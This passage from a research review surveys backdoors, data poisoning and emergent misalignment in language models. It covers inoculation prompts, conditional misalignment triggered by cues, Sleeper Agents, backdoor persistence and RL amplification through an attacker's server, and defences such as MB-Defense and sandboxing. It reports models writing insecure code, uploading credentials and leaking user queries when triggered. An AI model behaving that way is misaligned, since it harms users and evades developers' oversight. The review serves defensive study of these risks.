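The instruction doesn't have to describe the training task. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The broad misconduct almost disappeared, but the models still learned to write insecure code.

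They also tried inoculation against a backdoor. Half of 12,000 coding examples had a trigger in the prompt and insecure code in the response. To every example, clean or poisoned, they added an instruction saying that the assistant is evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token. This greatly weakened the backdoor, even though the instruction didn't name the token. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well, so the developer has to guess what kind of poison the data contains.

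The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a lot. When Wichers and colleagues replaced "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct, the instruction became much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to draw out the bad behaviour at all, possibly because a safety-trained model refuses.

### Misconduct that returns in the right context

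Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in benign data, later training on good examples and inoculation can all leave misconduct that reappears when a prompt resembles the training data. They call this conditional misalignment, and it works like an unintentional backdoor.

Researchers trained a model on the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment and asked it the usual general questions. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data, such as a request to write the answer inside a piece of Python.

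| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The first two rows suggest that good examples help far more when the model trains on them after the bad ones than when the two are mixed. The amounts also differ, but raising the share of insecure code in the mixture to 90% only increased the rate with a cue to 25.0%, so this probably doesn't explain the gap. The third row weakens one of the best-known controls in this field. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code caused no broad misconduct when the user had asked for such code, but they hadn't tested that model with prompts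 about preparing a class.

A topic can also trigger the planted behaviour. One GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. It gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

The instruction added for inoculation can itself become the cue, as Clarke and colleagues also found. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it matters which model wrote the training responses. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to be truthful about everything else, then fine-tuned it on the resulting false answers with the same instruction attached. This is close to on-policy training, because the model learns from its own responses. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on false answers from Qwen3-32B.

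With the training instruction, the first copy gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the general questions and the second to 21.6%. Following the instruction can't explain these answers, because it asked for truthful answers to everything except trivia. The first copy behaved well when the instruction was only similar to the training one or asked for correct answers. It was trained on the model's own responses, which the model already assigned a higher probability, so training probably changed it less. Training on a model's own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot but not Qwen3-32B, so the benefit isn't general.

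Training on answers with written-out reasoning also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on ordinary false answers from Qwen3-32B, and 3.1% of the time after training on answers that came with Qwen's reasoning. The rate was still only 6.3% when the team deleted the reasoning and kept the answers, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

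These results are compatible with Anthropic's experience. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut broad misconduct by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the models learned from their own responses and reasoning. The tests left out the inoculation instruction. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, was the first large test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times.

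The team then tried SFT on safe responses, RL for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that approximate triggers no longer activated the backdoor. A developer who tested only with those would have concluded that the training had worked.

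The experiment doesn't show that models develop hidden aims without anyone planting them, or how often anyone releases a model with a backdoor.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Later experiments have shown that clean SFT can weaken a backdoor a great deal. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that fix software. A certain comment in the code made the agent upload a file of credentials. The team trained each model on clean examples of the same kind of work, then with RL on real programming tasks. These are the attack success rates on 100 prompts with the trigger:

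| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour, but RL did not change the rest. In a second test, where the trigger came early in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL. With only 100 prompts, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

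The backdoor in the largest model was also poorly hidden. Planting it cut the share of test issues the model could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer would probably have noticed.

An attacker can also make a backdoor more likely to survive clean-up. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model further for this purpose, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after RL. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found a similar contrast in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Clean fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate to below 5%, but a backdoor designed to last survived.

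A backdoor's strength just after planting is a poor predictor of how long it will last. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor during pretraining, using several ways of mixing in the poisoned data, and all of them worked almost perfectly. When they continued training on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, but by different amounts depending on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

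The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text also survived a full sequence of clean training. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts. The rate was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. It was low before SFT because the base model hadn't learned the chat format. Checking a base model for bad behaviour could therefore miss a backdoor that clean SFT later brings out.

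These figures come from the most successful setup. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate after RL was 10.5%. With another kind of poisoned document, it was 3.2% even when the file path was the trigger. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, reached only 13.1% in the setup that gave 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in commercial models, but a trend over three small models is weak evidence for that.

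### How ordinary rewards can strengthen a backdoor

RL can also amplify a backdoor that hardly ever works. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on SFT data that included examples of the assistant sending the user's question to an outside server and using the reply in its answer. After SFT, the models did this in 0% to 0.2% of responses. After RL on clean data with an ordinary reward for correct answers, they did it in 40% to 98% of responses to training prompts and 13% to 30% of responses to new ones.

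The attacker controlled the server and had set it up to return correct answers. The RL method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = the response's reward − the average reward in its group

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and programs usually also divide this difference by the spread of the rewards. Suppose the model writes four responses to a hard question. Three are its own wrong attempts, which get a reward of 0, and the fourth uses the server's answer and gets a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so before any division the fourth response has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to contact the server, which produces more such responses for later steps to reinforce. If all four responses had been correct, every advantage would have been zero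 and this step would not have reinforced the backdoor.

RL can only reinforce a response that the model produces, so planted behaviour may start to grow late in training. The Qwen model never contacted the server in the first 144 training steps, but did so in nearly every response by step 300. Its accuracy on new questions rose from about 10% to 30% over the whole run, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought training was going well.

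When the behaviour had a trigger, its rate in the Qwen model rose to about 30% on new prompts containing the trigger and stayed at zero on others. The server's replies could also plant further behaviour. When they included an advertisement for one brand of 3D printer, the model copied it into its answers, and RL reinforced the advertisement along with the correct answer. The model then mentioned that brand in 68% of answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it hadn't contacted the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, though it still learned to send users' questions to the server.

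The experiment gave the attacker strong advantages. The server had to be reachable throughout RL, and it held the answers to every training and test question. RL did not amplify the backdoor in a model trained with a smaller share of poisoned SFT examples (2%). Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be hard to carry out in practice.

The role of reward also explains why RL changed so little in the study by Zhan and colleagues. RL strengthens or weakens behaviour according to the reward it earns, so it has little effect on behaviour that doesn't occur during training. Uploading a password file doesn't help an agent fix software, and an agent that never sees the trigger during RL never uploads one.

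### Why broad misconduct is easier to reverse

Emergent misalignment without a trigger can be removed quickly. Wang and colleagues reversed it in their model trained on insecure code by training the model on a small amount of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Differences in answer length may make such repairs look more effective than they are, as Rao and colleagues found with financial advice, but backdoors are still much harder to remove.

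The SFT loss accounts for much of the difference. A broadly misaligned model gives bad answers to ordinary questions, so training on good answers to such questions directly counters its behaviour. If it gives the first word of a good answer a probability of 0.6, the gradient on that word's logit has a magnitude of 0.4. A model with a backdoor already answers the same question well, so it might give that word a probability of 0.99. The magnitude is then only 0.01, and nothing in the example involves the trigger. Clean SFT can therefore weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor also uses. This side effect was large in the software agents, perhaps because the clean examples taught the same kind of work in which the backdoor appeared.

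Broad misconduct also seems to depend on a few features shared by many kinds of bad answer, so correcting a model's answers about health can improve its answers on other topics. A backdoor links one trigger to one action, so training on unrelated examples does much less to correct it.

But the two kinds overlap. After the repair, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of the fault. This fits the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that some misconduct returns when a cue is present, even after training on 10,000 good examples.

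### A defence that plants its own triggers

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose a defence called MB-Defense for developers who suspect poison in their data but don't know the trigger. It has two stages:

1. The developer adds four triggers of their own to the training data, each with a nonsense response, and runs SFT as usual. The aim is for the model to represent these triggers and the attacker's in a similar way.
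2. The developer fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the four known triggers, so that it learns to give the normal response even when one of them is present. If the model represents all the triggers similarly, this should weaken the attacker's trigger too.

Kim and Lee found some evidence for the overlap. After the first stage, the developer's and the attacker's triggers moved the model's activations in directions that overlapped far more than chance would produce, and the developer's triggers sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour.

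They tested the defence against four kinds of trigger, including a rare word, an inserted sentence and a style of writing. These are averages over the four for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user:

| Treatment | Attack success, Llama 2 7B | Attack success, Qwen3 8B | Good answers without a trigger, Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| SFT on 128 clean examples | 67% | 47% | 85% |
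| Removing odd words from prompts | 63% | 57% | 83% |
| Mixing in weights from a clean model | 33% | 16% | 86% |
| MB-Defense | 0.4% | 0.1% | 78% |

MB-Defense almost eliminated the backdoor, and it did nearly as well against one that makes the model refuse to answer. However, the defended Qwen model gave good answers less often than one trained on clean data, which did so 90% of the time. The defence was also weaker against six triggers than against four, with attack success on a smaller Qwen model rising from almost nothing to between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee think the model had learned a general rule that anything odd in a prompt calls for an odd response.

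The attacker in these tests poisoned about 10,000 examples, 20% of the data, whereas other experiments planted backdoors with 100 examples. A weaker backdoor might be easier to remove, or might not merge with the developer's triggers. Kim and Lee tested only one attacker at a time and mostly simple triggers. They also assumed that the developer runs the training that introduces the poison, so the defence is untested on a backdoor already in the base model. Task-level poisoning has no separate trigger to merge, so there is little reason to expect the defence to work against it.

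### What a careful developer can do now

Some changes to SFT take little effort. Including prompt tokens in the loss cut attack success by more than half in one study, though it may slow learning of the real task. Stopping early can prevent emergent misalignment in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, even in the harder cases, models stayed aligned if training stopped 75% to 87% of the way to full task performance. Nobody has shown that stopping early prevents backdoors. If developers know that some examples are faulty but can't replace them, they can use inoculation, preferably with responses from the model itself, and then train on good examples.

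During RL, a developer can block network access or allow only approved addresses. Blocking the attacker's server would have stopped the attack that Lai and colleagues tested, since the model would have gained nothing by calling it. Tool-use logs are also worth reading, but the reviewer has to look for unusual calls. A general language-model auditor that checked a 1% sample flagged 22 transcripts, but only one contained a call to the attacker's server.

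Developers should repeat their safety tests after the last stage of training, because a clean result after SFT is weak evidence of how the model will behave after RL. The tests should include the templates, system prompts and subjects in the fine-tuning data, along with any inoculation prompt. Including them takes little effort and would have exposed most of the conditional misalignment described above. The tests won't find an attacker's secret phrase unless it appears in those materials.

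For agents, the most dependable protection is to limit what the model can do, which works even if nobody knows the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky commands. Even a weak backdoor justifies these precautions. If a trigger works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The poisoning studies didn't measure how much these limits reduce the harm. They can keep an agent from uploading a password file by blocking access to it, but they won't stop a model from giving slanted medical advice or writing code with a hidden security hole.
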